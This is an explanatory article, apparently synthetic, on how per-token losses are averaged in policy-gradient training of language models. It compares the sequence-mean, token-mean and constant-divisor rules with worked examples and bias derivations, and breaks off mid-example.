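# How token losses are averaged in policy-gradient training of language models

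## From sampled answers to a single loss value

Policy-gradient training is a form of reinforcement learning. A language model produces answers, a grader scores them, and an optimiser adjusts the model's parameters so that high-scoring answers become more probable. Developers use this method after pretraining, often on mathematics or programming problems where software can check the result. The training code calculates a loss term for every token of every sampled answer, then combines these terms into the single number that the optimiser needs. Because answers differ in length, the way the terms are combined determines how much weight a token in a short answer has relative to a token in a long one.

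### Tokens, responses and rewards

A language model generates text in tokens, each roughly a short word or a piece of a longer one. Given a question $q$ and the tokens so far, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The sampling software draws one, appends it, and repeats. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a decision process whose state is the question plus the text generated so far. The process stops when the model emits a special end token or reaches its token limit. The complete answer is the response $y$, and its length $T$ is the number of tokens in it. Sampling determines the length as well as the wording, so one response can be several times as long as another to the same question.

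The probability of a whole response is the product of its token probabilities, the form from which *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) also starts:

$$\pi_\theta(y \mid q) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi_\theta(y_t \mid q, y_{<t}),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters and $y_{<t}$ for the tokens before position $t$. The logarithm turns the product into a sum, so the log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens.

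The reward $R$ is a single number for the whole response. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, it is 1 if the response contains the correct final answer and 0 otherwise. Tokens are not graded individually, so when a mistake makes the final answer wrong, the correct steps before it receive the same reward of 0 as the mistake itself.

### The policy gradient

Training aims to raise the expected reward $J(\theta)$, the average reward over questions and over the responses the model would give to them. For one question,

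$$J(\theta) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid q)\, R(y).$$

The grader does not depend on $\theta$, so differentiation acts only on the probabilities. Since $\nabla \pi = \pi\, \nabla \log \pi$,

$$\nabla J = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid q)\, R(y)\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y \mid q) = \mathbb{E}[R\,S], \qquad S = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid q, y_{<t}).$$

The vector $S$, called the score of the response, points in the direction of parameter space that makes the response more probable. We can't sum over all possible responses, but we can estimate the expectation by sampling a few and averaging $R\,S$ over them. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (Shen, Luo and colleagues, 2026) gives the same derivation for general decision problems, where the probability of a sequence also includes terms for how the environment reacts. Those terms do not contain $\theta$, so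 they vanish on differentiation.

The score is a sum over tokens and is not divided by the number of tokens. The same sum appears in Williams (1992), *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, which introduced this family of algorithms. Williams considered a network that acts for several time steps and receives a single reward at the end. His rule changes each weight by the product of a rate factor, the reward minus a baseline, and the sum over time steps of the gradient of the log-probability. He proved that if all weights share one rate factor, the average change equals that factor times the gradient of expected reward. The theorem requires that the baseline be independent of the network's outputs and that the rate factor depend only on the weights and the episode number.

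A baseline is a number $b$ subtracted from the reward before the update. It leaves the average update unchanged because the score has expectation zero:

$$\mathbb{E}[S] = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid q)\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y \mid q) = \sum_y \nabla \pi_\theta(y \mid q) = \nabla 1 = 0.$$

The probabilities of all responses sum to 1 for any parameter values, so their gradients sum to zero. Therefore, $\mathbb{E}[(R-b)\,S] = \mathbb{E}[R\,S]$ for any $b$ that does not depend on the sampled response. This equality generally fails when each score $S$ is divided by the length of its response.

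A baseline is used to reduce noise in the gradient estimate. Suppose a question has two possible one-token answers, "yes" (correct) and "no", and the model has a single parameter $\theta$ that gives "yes" the probability $p = 1/(1+e^{-\theta})$. The score is $1-p$ for "yes" and $-p$ for "no". At $p = 0.5$ and without a baseline, a sampled "yes" contributes 0.5 to the gradient estimate and a sampled "no" contributes 0, for an average of 0.25. A baseline of 0.5 keeps this average and removes the noise, because "yes" then contributes $(1-0.5)(0.5) = 0.25$ and "no" contributes $(0-0.5)(-0.5) = 0.25$.

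Subtracting the mean reward reduces the variance at even odds, but it can increase it at other odds. At $p = 0.9$, subtracting the mean reward of 0.9 leaves the average at 0.09 but raises the variance from 0.0009 to about 0.058, because the rare "no" now produces a large correction. The identity guarantees only that the average stays the same. Williams acknowledged that his analysis gave no basis for preferring one baseline to another, although the general belief was that comparing rewards with a running average helped.

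### Groups and advantages

Current methods for language models mostly take their baseline from a group: the several responses, $G$ in number, that the model samples for the same question. The baseline is the mean reward of the group, and the advantage of response $i$ is its reward minus that mean,

$$A_i = R_i - \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} R_j.$$

If one response out of four is correct, the mean reward is 0.25, so the correct response has advantage 0.75 and each of the others has $-0.25$. The update makes the correct response more probable and the others less probable. If all four are correct or all four are wrong, every advantage is zero and the question contributes nothing to the update.

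Strictly, the group mean breaks Williams's condition on baselines, since it contains the reward of the very response it is subtracted from. The damage is slight. For two different responses $i$ and $j$ to the same question, $R_j$ and $S_i$ are independent, so $\mathbb{E}[R_j S_i] = 0$. Only the response's own share of the mean survives, and

$$\mathbb{E}[A_i S_i] = \left(1 - \frac{1}{G}\right)\nabla J.$$

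The average update is the gradient of expected reward, scaled down by a fixed factor. Liu and colleagues reach the same conclusion in a different way. They multiply the advantage by $G/(G-1)$ to get the leave-one-out advantage, in which the baseline for each response is the mean reward of the others. In the group of four, this changes 0.75 to 1 and $-0.25$ to $-1/3$. The fixed factor can be absorbed into the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. "Unbiased" here therefore means that the average update is a fixed positive multiple of the gradient of expected reward.

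GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), the method that made groups popular, also divides the advantage by the standard deviation of the rewards in the group. This enlarges the advantages for questions that the model answers correctly almost always or almost never. Liu and colleagues consider this a bias and remove the division. Lambert (2026) notes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that removing it gives less weight to a hard question with only one correct response in the group, which may be just the kind of question worth learning from. Either way, the division scales all advantages in a group by the same factor, so it shifts weight between questions but not between short and long responses to the same question.

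In group methods, all tokens of a response share the same advantage. Lambert contrasts this with older methods, which often train a second network to predict the reward still to come at each position and so give each token its own advantage. Sharing one advantage saves the memory and effort of a second network, but it does not try to identify which tokens mattered. Williams had already found this approach especially slow in early simulations, and he blamed the even spreading of credit and blame over all past steps.

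### The clipped loss for one token

Generating responses is expensive, so training code often takes several gradient steps on the same batch (one to four is common, according to Lambert). After the first step the model is no longer quite the one that produced the responses. Most methods handle this with a loss from Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, usually known as PPO. For token $t$ of response $i$, let $\rho_{i,t}$ be the token's probability under the current parameters divided by its probability under the parameters that generated it. The loss is

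$$\ell_{i,t} = -\min\big(\rho_{i,t} A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\, A_i\big),$$

where "clip" replaces any value outside the interval by the nearest end of it, and $\varepsilon$ is a small constant such as 0.2. The minus sign is there because optimisers minimise.

If a token had probability 0.20 when the model sampled it and its response has a positive advantage, the loss pushes the probability up until it reaches 0.24. The loss then goes flat, and the token stops contributing to the gradient. If the advantage is negative, the loss pushes the probability down until it reaches 0.16. Clipping applies only in the direction of the push, so if the advantage is positive but the probability falls to 0.10, for instance, the token still contributes to the gradient, which pushes its probability back up.

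Schulman and colleagues tested whether limiting large policy changes was necessary on seven simulated robotics tasks, with three runs on each. They scaled the scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. The average score was 0.82 with clipping at $\varepsilon = 0.2$. It was $-0.39$, worse than random, with neither clipping nor any other penalty on large changes, mostly because performance collapsed on one task.

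On the first update after sampling, none of this has any effect. The current and the sampling parameters coincide, every ratio is 1, and the gradient of the ratio equals the gradient of the log-probability. The gradient of the token's loss is then

$$\nabla \ell_{i,t} = -A_i\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_{i,t} \mid q, y_{i,<t}),$$

which is the token's term in the plain policy gradient with the sign reversed. Summed over the response, these terms give $-A_i S_i$. On later updates the ratio multiplies each token's gradient, and the clipped tokens contribute nothing.

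### From many terms to one number

At this stage, the training code holds a table of token losses, with one row per response and rows of unequal length. A mask removes the tokens of the question, which the model did not generate. The software that computes gradients starts from a single number, so the training code must reduce the table to one value. According to Lambert, anyone implementing a policy gradient for language models must decide how to aggregate the per-token losses.

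The choice between summing and averaging the loss mattered little in the older literature, because the number of terms was constant. Williams derived his rule for episodes with a fixed number of steps. Schulman and colleagues wrote their objective as an average over time steps, but their algorithm collects segments of fixed length from a fixed number of parallel simulations. Dividing by a constant has the same effect as lowering the learning rate.

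The two ways of averaging token losses no longer agree when responses vary in length. Suppose a correct response has 100 tokens and a wrong one to the same question has 1,000, with advantages of 0.5 and $-0.5$. If the code divides each response's summed loss by its own length, a token in the correct response gets ten times the weight of a token in the wrong one. If it uses a common divisor, every token gets the same weight, so the wrong response contributes ten times as many equally weighted terms to the update. The two methods therefore move the parameters in different directions even though the rewards are identical.

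Dividing the summed token losses by some number is convenient, because the sum grows with the number and length of the responses, and the size of the training step would grow with it. The derivation of the policy gradient does not include a divisor. Lambert says that the division by response length in common versions of the PPO loss comes from implementation practice, not from the formal derivation, and Liu and colleagues accordingly write the PPO objective for language models as a plain sum over tokens.

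All the usual ways to combine the terms fit one pattern. Multiply every token loss in response $i$ by a coefficient $c_i$ and add everything up:

$$L = \sum_i c_i \sum_{t=1}^{T_i} \ell_{i,t}.$$

On the first update after sampling, the optimiser then moves the parameters along

$$-\nabla L = \sum_i c_i\, A_i\, S_i.$$

The coefficient $c_i$ is the token weight. Multiplying it by the length $T_i$ gives the response weight, which is the response's share of the update before its advantage is applied. *HISPO* (2026), a paper on a related training method, writes the gradient of one such loss in nearly this form, with a single coefficient in front of the advantages and the token gradients.

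A developer can learn very little from the value of $L$. On the first update each token's loss is $-A_i$, and the advantages in a group add up to zero, so a rule that weights all responses equally gives a loss of exactly zero even though its gradient is not zero. How $c_i$ varies matters more, both between the responses in one batch and from one batch to the next. A constant $c_i$ only scales the learning rate. If the code computes $c_i$ from the lengths of the sampled responses, it depends on the model's outputs, and Williams's theorem no longer applies.

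Each averaging rule is a choice of the coefficient $c_i$. The original GRPO uses a sequence mean, its successor DAPO uses a token mean, and Dr. GRPO, proposed by Liu and colleagues, uses a constant divisor. Given the same responses, advantages and token losses, these rules differ only in $c_i$.

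## The three averaging rules and the weight each gives a token

To compare the three rules, suppose the model gives four responses to question A. The two correct responses have 100 and 300 tokens, and the two incorrect ones have 200 and 1,000. The group therefore has $G = 4$ responses and $N = 1{,}600$ tokens. The mean reward is 0.5, so each correct response has advantage 0.5 and each incorrect one has $-0.5$.

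### The sequence-mean rule

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, introduced GRPO in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which describes the training of a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems. GRPO averages the token losses within each response and then averages these means across the group:

$$L_{\text{seq}} = \frac{\bar\ell_1 + \dots + \bar\ell_G}{G}, \qquad \bar\ell_i = \frac{\ell_{i,1} + \dots + \ell_{i,T_i}}{T_i}.$$

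The token weight is $c_i = 1/(G\,T_i)$, and the response weight is $1/G$. In the example, each response has 25% of the weight whatever its length, split equally among its tokens. The token weights are 1/400 and 1/1,200 in the correct responses and 1/800 and 1/4,000 in the incorrect ones. A token in the shortest response has ten times the weight of a token in the longest.

*DeepSeekMath* describes GRPO without giving a reason for dividing by response length. The PPO formula that the paper starts from already includes this division. Liu and colleagues also found it in older PPO code, and they suspect that it came from pretraining. In pretraining, developers pack text into fixed-length contexts, so averaging over a context divides by a constant. When each row instead holds one sampled response, the same code divides by that response's length, which varies.

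In the original GRPO, each token's term also includes a penalty for moving away from a reference model, and the token weight multiplies this penalty too. DAPO and Dr. GRPO, both proposed later, omit the penalty.

### The token-mean rule

In March 2025, researchers at ByteDance, Tsinghua University and the University of Hong Kong published *DAPO* (2025), a modified GRPO for training models that reason at length. One of its changes is to add up all token losses in the group and divide once, by the total number of tokens:

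$$L_{\text{tok}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\sum_{t=1}^{T_i}\ell_{i,t}, \qquad N = \sum_{i=1}^{G} T_i.$$

Every token now has weight $1/N$, and a response has weight $T_i/N$. In the example, each token has weight 1/1,600. The correct answers have 6.25% and 18.75% of the weight, and the incorrect ones have 12.5% and 62.5%.

*DAPO* gives two reasons for the change, both based on the low weight that the sequence-mean rule gives to tokens in long responses. The model learns too little from the reasoning in good long responses, and the penalty on each token in bad ones is too weak. Very long responses in the paper's experiments often contained gibberish and repetition, and the paper says the weak penalty caused an unhealthy growth in response length and in the randomness of the model's choices. Under the token-mean rule, a pattern that raises or lowers the reward is encouraged or discouraged equally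 in short and long responses.

Longer responses made the differences in token weight much larger. DeepSeek limited responses to 1,024 tokens, so under the sequence-mean rule a token in a 100-token response could have about ten times the weight of a token in the longest possible response. The DAPO runs had a limit of 20,480 tokens, which raises that ratio to about 200.

*Learning When to Think* (2026) uses the token-mean rule for a similar reason. It trains a model with brief and long reasoning modes, and the sequence-mean rule would give weaker gradients to tokens in the long mode, which handles the hardest problems.

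These arguments assume that every token deserves equal weight. If every response deserves equal weight instead, the token-mean rule is objectionable because it gives one bad answer in the example 62.5% of the weight. *EviRover* (2026) objects to the rule for this reason in models that act over many steps. The advantages in a group add up to zero, so their weighted sum is also zero when all responses have equal weight. Under the token-mean rule, the weighted sum is not zero whenever length and advantage are correlated. In the example, the sequence-mean rule gives the correct answers a total weighted advantage of $0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.25$ and the incorrect ones $-0.25$. Under the token-mean rule, the totals are $0.5 \times 0.25 = 0.125$ and $0.5 \times (-0.75) = -0.375$.

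*Balanced Aggregation* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) traces the same imbalance to average lengths. With rewards of 0 and 1, the token-mean rule weights the correct and incorrect sides of the update in proportion to the average length of their responses. In the example, these averages are 200 and 600 tokens, so the ratio is one to three. The plain policy gradient also sums over tokens and has the same imbalance, so the imbalance is not an error in itself.

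Tokens that several responses share show the opposite pattern. Fontana, Simoni and colleagues (2026), in *On the Hidden Objective Biases of Group-based Reinforcement Learning*, consider responses that begin with the same words. At these positions the preceding text is identical, so each response contributes the same gradient vector, multiplied by its own token weight and advantage. Suppose all four answers in the example open with the same ten tokens. Under the token-mean rule, the contributions cancel:

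$$\frac{0.5 + 0.5 - 0.5 - 0.5}{1{,}600} = 0.$$

Under the sequence-mean rule, they do not:

$$0.5\left(\frac{1}{400} + \frac{1}{1{,}200} - \frac{1}{800} - \frac{1}{4{,}000}\right) \approx 0.00092.$$

The update therefore makes the shared opening more probable, even though an opening common to all four answers cannot explain why two were right and two wrong. A token that occurs only in the 100-token correct answer gets a push of $0.5/400 = 0.00125$, and the push on a shared token is nearly three quarters as strong. So the sequence-mean rule keeps the advantages balanced between whole responses but not at shared positions, and the token-mean rule does the reverse.

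### The constant-divisor rule

Four days after the DAPO paper, Liu and colleagues proposed Dr. GRPO, short for "GRPO Done Right". They also object to dividing by response length, mainly because the policy gradient contains no such division. They call the result a length bias, because short correct responses receive larger updates per token than long correct ones, and long incorrect responses receive smaller penalties than short incorrect ones. In the example, the sequence-mean rule pushes down each token of the 200-token wrong answer five times as hard as each token of the 1,000-token wrong answer.

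Their remedy is to replace the response length by a constant $K$ that does not depend on what the model has sampled:

$$L_{\text{const}} = \frac{1}{G\,K}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\sum_{t=1}^{T_i}\ell_{i,t}.$$

The token weight is $1/(GK)$, and the response weight is $T_i/(GK)$. The suggested value of $K$ is the largest number of tokens the model may generate. With a limit of 2,000 tokens, every token in the example has weight 1/8,000.

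| Answer | Length | Sequence-mean: token weight | Sequence-mean: response weight | Token-mean: token weight | Token-mean: response weight | Constant divisor: token weight | Constant divisor: response weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100 | 1/400 | 0.25 | 1/1,600 | 0.0625 | 1/8,000 | 0.0125 |
| Correct | 300 | 1/1,200 | 0.25 | 1/1,600 | 0.1875 | 1/8,000 | 0.0375 |
| Incorrect | 200 | 1/800 | 0.25 | 1/1,600 | 0.125 | 1/8,000 | 0.025 |
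| Incorrect | 1,000 | 1/4,000 | 0.25 | 1/1,600 | 0.625 | 1/8,000 | 0.125 |

The response weights under the constant-divisor rule add up to 0.2 instead of 1, but each response's share of that total is the same as under the token-mean rule: 6.25%, 18.75%, 12.5% and 62.5%.

Within one group, the token-mean and constant-divisor rules differ only in scale. Let $g = \sum_i A_i S_i$ be the sum of the scores, each multiplied by its advantage. On the first update after sampling, the token-mean rule moves the parameters along $g/1{,}600$ and the constant-divisor rule moves them along $g/8{,}000$. The constant-divisor gradient is one fifth as large because the average response length divided by $K$ is 400/2,000. The two gradients also have the same direction on later updates, because for a given group one loss is a constant multiple of the other at any parameter values. The sequence-mean update is not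 a multiple of $g$ unless all responses have the same length or the scores happen to combine in a way that makes it one.

Huang and colleagues class DAPO and Dr. GRPO together as token aggregation. This is accurate for a single group, where both rules give an update in the same direction, but the directions can differ when a batch contains several groups.

Comparing the rules by absolute gradient size can mislead. Lambert's *Lecture 4* uses one response of 5 tokens and another of 10, and lists token gradients of 0.20 and 0.10 for the sequence-mean rule, 0.067 for the token-mean rule, and 0.10 for the constant-divisor rule with $K = 10$. The sequence-mean and constant-divisor figures omit the division by the number of responses, which is 2. With that division, the sequence-mean rule gives 0.10 and 0.05, and the constant-divisor rule gives 0.05. The division doesn't change the ratio between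 token gradients in the short and long responses, which is what distinguishes the rules.

With the simplest constant, $K = 1$, the loss is the sum of the token losses in each response, averaged over the responses. Liu and colleagues write their final objective in this form and use a larger constant only in their code. In the example, each token now has a weight of 1/4, and the four responses have weights of 25, 75, 50 and 250. *ARLArena* (2026), a study of training models that act as agents, lists the plain sum and the sum with length normalisation as separate rules. If the normaliser is a fixed constant, the two rules differ only in scale.

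### One question or a whole batch

A training batch normally contains many questions, so "the total number of tokens" can mean the tokens in one group or in the whole batch. Suppose the batch contains question A and a second question, B. The model gives four 100-token answers to question B, and one is correct. The answers to question B total 400 tokens, and those in the whole batch total 2,000.

If the code computes a token mean for each question and then averages the two means, each question has half the weight. A token in question A has weight $\tfrac{1}{2} \times 1/1{,}600 = 1/3{,}200$, and a token in question B has weight $\tfrac{1}{2} \times 1/400 = 1/800$. If the code instead divides the summed token losses by the number of tokens in the batch, every token has weight 1/2,000, and question A has 80% of the weight because it has 80% of the tokens.

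| Rule | Token weight, question A | Token weight, question B | Share of question A | Share of question B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence-mean | 1/800 to 1/8,000 | 1/800 | 50% | 50% |
| Token-mean for each question, then averaged | 1/3,200 | 1/800 | 50% | 50% |
| Token-mean over the batch | 1/2,000 | 1/2,000 | 80% | 20% |
| Constant divisor, $K = 2{,}000$ | 1/16,000 | 1/16,000 | 80% | 20% |

Let $g_A$ and $g_B$ be the sums $\sum_i A_i S_i$ for the two questions. The batch-wide token mean moves the parameters along $(g_A + g_B)/2{,}000$, and the constant-divisor rule moves them in the same direction, along $(g_A + g_B)/16{,}000$. The token mean for each question gives $g_A/3{,}200 + g_B/800$, which generally points in a different direction because it weights each token of question B four times as much as each token of question A.

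Averaging per question combines features of the token-mean and sequence-mean rules. Tokens within a question get equal weight, as under the token-mean rule, but each question also gets the same total weight however long its answers are, as under the sequence-mean rule. Even a token in a short answer to question A has a low weight, because the other answers to that question are long.

The formula printed in *DAPO* is of this kind. It divides by the token total of one group, inside an average over questions. *Learning When to Think* also divides by the token total of one group. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three averages: a sample average, in which each response counts equally; a prompt average, in which each question counts equally; and a token average over the whole batch. It classifies the original GRPO as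 a sample average and DAPO as a prompt average, and uses the prompt average in its own training recipe.

Other descriptions of the rule average over the whole batch. Lambert divides by the number of tokens in the batch and attributes this to DAPO. *Part I* (2025), a comparison of common training choices, likewise adds up the losses of all tokens from all samples before dividing. So "the DAPO loss" or "token-level loss" in a paper may refer to either version, and readers can tell which only from the paper's formula or code.

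*ARLArena* also defines the token mean over the batch and calls it invariant to length at the sequence level. This is true only of the token weight, because the response weight is proportional to the response's length.

The scope also matters for questions that carry no information. If all four answers to question B were correct, their advantages would be zero, and so would $g_B$. The 400 tokens would still count in the batch total, so each token of question A would have weight 1/2,000. If the code dropped question B before averaging, that weight would rise to 1/1,600. DAPO discards such questions and samples new ones until the batch is full, while Khatri and colleagues drop them without replacement. In both cases, the discarded tokens don't count toward the divisor.

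### Scale from one batch to the next

The batch-wide token mean and the constant-divisor rule give gradients in the same direction for any one batch, but they can train the model differently over many batches. Suppose one batch has eight responses totaling 2,000 tokens, and the next has eight responses totaling 8,000. The token-mean rule lowers the weight of each token from 1/2,000 to 1/8,000, so the response weights add up to 1 in both batches, while the constant-divisor rule keeps the token weight at 1/16,000, so the sum of the response weights rises from 0.125 to 0.5.

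Over the two batches, the constant-divisor rule therefore gives every token the same weight, while the token-mean rule gives a token from the short batch four times the weight of one from the long batch. Token weights under the token-mean rule change often in practice. In the DAPO runs, the model generated 16 responses to each of 512 questions, and the training code split these 8,192 responses into 16 updates of 512 responses each. The token total can differ between any two of these updates.

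The optimiser reduces the effect of gradient scale. AdamW, the standard choice for this kind of training, divides a running average of each parameter's gradient by the square root of a running average of the squared gradient. If every gradient in the run is twice as large, the numerator and denominator both double and the step stays the same. Fontana and colleagues prove this for rewards multiplied by a constant, provided that the loss has no extra penalty term. A fixed divisor rescales the gradient in the same way, so choosing $K = 2{,}000$ instead of $K = 1$ should make little difference under AdamW, even though the raw gradient is 2,000 times smaller.

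The factor cancels completely only if it stays constant throughout training. AdamW's running averages combine gradients from many updates, so a factor that changes with each batch's token total does not fully cancel. The constant-divisor rule has the same problem if developers raise the token limit partway through a run because, as Liu and colleagues note, their constant changes with the limit. Doubling $K$ halves the weight of every later token relative to earlier ones.

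The cancellation can also fail when gradients are very small, because AdamW adds a small number to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. Fontana and colleagues give $10^{-8}$ as the usual value and report that some reinforcement learning code uses $10^{-5}$, which may be comparable to the gradients. Khatri and colleagues set it to $10^{-15}$ to avoid this problem. Liu and colleagues remark that other constants work too, with differences in gradient size. One practical consequence is that in the many training programs that cap the overall size of the gradient, a large $K$ makes the cap less likely to take effect.

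### Division by the standard deviation

Besides changing the averaging rule, Dr. GRPO removes GRPO's division of the advantages by the group's standard deviation, which shifts weight between questions. When rewards are 0 or 1 and a fraction $p$ of a group's responses is correct, the standard deviation is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. Half of the responses to question A are correct, so the standard deviation is 0.5, and dividing by it doubles every advantage to 1 or $-1$. In a group of 16 with one correct response, the division multiplies the advantages by about 4.1.

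Developers can choose the averaging rule and the treatment of the standard deviation independently. Fontana and colleagues compare ten methods in a common notation, including a version of GRPO from DeepSeek's later V3.2 model that keeps the division by response length but drops the division by the standard deviation.

| Method | Averaging rule | Divides by the group's standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
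| Original GRPO | Sequence-mean | Yes |
| GRPO in DeepSeek-V3.2 | Sequence-mean | No |
| DAPO | Token-mean | Yes |
| Dr. GRPO | Constant divisor | No |

Dividing by the token total and dividing by the standard deviation are easiest to confuse when the token mean is taken per question, because both then shift weight between questions. DAPO's printed formula divides each question's sum by its token total and by the standard deviation of its rewards. Question B has one correct answer in four, so its standard deviation is about 0.43, against 0.5 for question A. Question B's smaller token total multiplies its influence relative to question A by 4, and its smaller standard deviation multiplies it by a further 1.15, or about 4.6 in total. Dr. GRPO uses neither division, so either could explain a difference in training between the two methods.

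The same problem affects comparisons between the original GRPO and Dr. GRPO. Liu and colleagues compared the two complete methods, which differ in both the averaging rule and the normalisation of advantages. Huang and colleagues isolated the averaging rule by varying it within DAPO while keeping the normalisation, clipping and sampling fixed. Khatri and colleagues tested averaging and normalisation as separate choices. One of their normalisation options divides the advantages by a standard deviation computed over the whole batch. This scales every advantage in the batch by the same factor, so it does not shift weight between questions or responses.

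## Which rule follows the gradient of expected reward

On the first update after sampling, the constant-divisor rule is unbiased, meaning that its average update is a fixed positive multiple of $\nabla J$. The sequence-mean rule is biased. The token-mean rule is also biased, by an amount that depends on how many responses share one divisor. The bias is tiny when a large batch shares one divisor, but if each question has its own divisor, extra samples do not remove the bias.

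### The constant-divisor rule

The constant-divisor rule moves the parameters along $\frac{1}{GK}\sum_i A_i S_i$. With the group mean as baseline, each term $A_i S_i$ has expectation $(1-1/G)\nabla J$, so for one question

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{GK}\sum_{i=1}^{G} A_i S_i\right] = \frac{1}{K}\left(1-\frac{1}{G}\right)\nabla J.$$

Neither factor depends on the question or on what the model wrote, so the average over a batch of questions is the same multiple of the full gradient, and the rule is unbiased. The factor $1-1/G$ is 0.75 for groups of 4 and about 0.94 for groups of 16. It must be the same for every question, so code with groups of different sizes should use the leave-one-out baseline, which removes it.

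Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization*, rewrite the leave-one-out gradient as an average over all pairs of responses in the group, where each pair contributes

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(R_i - R_j)(S_i - S_j).$$

A pair of responses with equal rewards contributes nothing to the gradient. A pair with one correct and one incorrect response raises the probability of the correct one relative to the incorrect one. In a group of two correct and two incorrect responses, four of the six pairs contribute. Zhou and colleagues call this a GRPO-type gradient, but their formula sums over tokens without dividing by response length, so their results apply to the constant-divisor rule and not to the original GRPO.

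*Heterogeneous Adaptive Policy Optimization* (2025) uses "bias" in a different sense. It describes a "systematic negative bias" in DAPO, because long incorrect responses outweigh short correct ones, and proposes centring the advantages over all tokens. If every token of a response has the same advantage, this centring is equivalent to changing the baseline. Under a constant divisor, that leaves the average update unchanged as long as the baseline is independent of the response. The imbalance can therefore affect the noise, but it does not bias the update in the sense used here.

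### Errors common to all three rules

The constant-divisor rule is exact only under some conditions, which have nothing to do with the choice of averaging rule. One is that the code does not divide advantages by the group's standard deviation. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, work out the effect of this division for rewards of 0 and 1. If a question has success rate $p$, then with large groups the update follows the gradient of $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$ instead of $p$:

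$$\nabla\, 2\arcsin\sqrt{p} = \frac{\nabla p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}.$$

For a single question, this is a positive multiple of the right gradient. The multiple varies across questions, from 2 at $p = 0.5$ to 3.3 at $p = 0.1$ and 10 at $p = 0.01$. Small groups limit this effect because real training uses the standard deviation of the sampled group, as *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) stresses. With groups of 16, the multiple at $p = 0.01$ is about 4 instead of 10.

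Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer the arcsine, or any other increasing function, to $p$ itself. They add that a model flexible enough to answer every question correctly would reach the same optimum with any of these functions. Their analysis leaves out the division by response length.

Another condition is that the responses come from the current model, but after the first step on a batch they come from a slightly older one. An exact correction would multiply a response's gradient by the ratio of its new probability to its old one, which is the product of all its token ratios. The PPO loss multiplies each token's gradient by that token's ratio alone. If each of 1,000 tokens has become 0.1% more probable, the ratio for the response is $1.001^{1000} \approx 2.7$, but the loss multiplies each token's gradient by only 1.001. *Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization* (2026)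 identifies this as a trade-off in GRPO that introduces a systematic bias but lowers variance.

*Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs* (Zheng, Lin and colleagues, 2025) justifies the simplification as a first-order approximation. If each token ratio is $1+\delta_t$ with small $\delta_t$, the product is close to $1+\sum_t \delta_t$, and the token-level loss computes the gradient of this sum. In the example above, the approximation gives 2, so it is already poor. The gradients agree exactly when the current policy is the one that produced the samples, as *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also shows.

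Even the first update can deviate slightly from the gradient of expected reward. Developers usually generate responses with one program and train with another, and Zheng and colleagues point out that the two calculate slightly different probabilities for the same tokens. Clipping adds another error on later updates because it removes some tokens from the gradient. Fontana and colleagues prove that AdamW can still push the parameters further into the clipped region after the gradient there has vanished, because its running average contains earlier gradients.

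DAPO discards questions whose responses all have the same reward. This is harmless by comparison, because those groups of responses would have contributed zero to the update. If the code keeps drawing questions at random until it has a fixed number of groups with differing rewards, the expected update under a constant divisor is the usual one divided by the overall probability that a group's rewards differ. This changes the update's scale, by a factor that drifts as the model improves, but not its direction.

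### The sequence-mean rule

The sequence-mean rule divides the score of each response by its length. To find the average update, we need one identity. For any number $f$ that depends only on the question and the response, the derivation of the policy gradient works with $f$ in place of the reward and gives

$$\mathbb{E}[f\,S] = \nabla\,\mathbb{E}[f].$$

Substituting $R/T$ and then $1/T$ for $f$ yields

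$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{(R-b)\,S}{T}\right] = \nabla\,\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{R}{T}\right] - b\,\nabla\,\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{T}\right].$$

Schwab (2026) derives this formula and studies its consequences in *Ascent Conditions for Length-Normalized Single-Rollout Policy Updates*. He considers batches with one response per question and uses the batch's mean reward as the baseline. The same calculation applies to a group of responses to one question, except that $b$ becomes the success rate $J$ and the whole expression is multiplied by $1-1/G$.

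Without a baseline, only $\nabla\,\mathbb{E}[R/T]$ remains. The rule then maximises the average reward per token, so a correct response of 100 tokens counts ten times as much as one of 1,000 tokens.

With a baseline $b$, the last term also matters. In the plain policy gradient, the corresponding term is $b$ times the gradient of the constant 1, which is zero. Here it is $b$ times the gradient of the average inverse length, which is generally not zero because the parameters affect response length. Changing the baseline therefore changes the average direction of the update as well as its noise.

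The formula can also be read as a policy gradient for a different reward, $(R-b)/T$. For question A, the correct answers of 100 and 300 tokens have effective rewards of 0.005 and 0.0017, and the incorrect answers of 200 and 1,000 tokens have effective rewards of $-0.0025$ and $-0.0005$. The signs still match correctness, but because the probabilities of all responses sum to one, a correct response can lose probability to another correct response whose effective reward is much larger.

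### An update that lowers the success rate

Schwab gives an example in which this competition makes the model worse. A model can give three answers to a question: an incorrect one of length 100, a correct one of length 1 and another correct one of length 100. Their probabilities are 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8, so the success rate is 0.9. The model has one parameter per answer, called a logit, and the probabilities are proportional to the exponentials of the logits.

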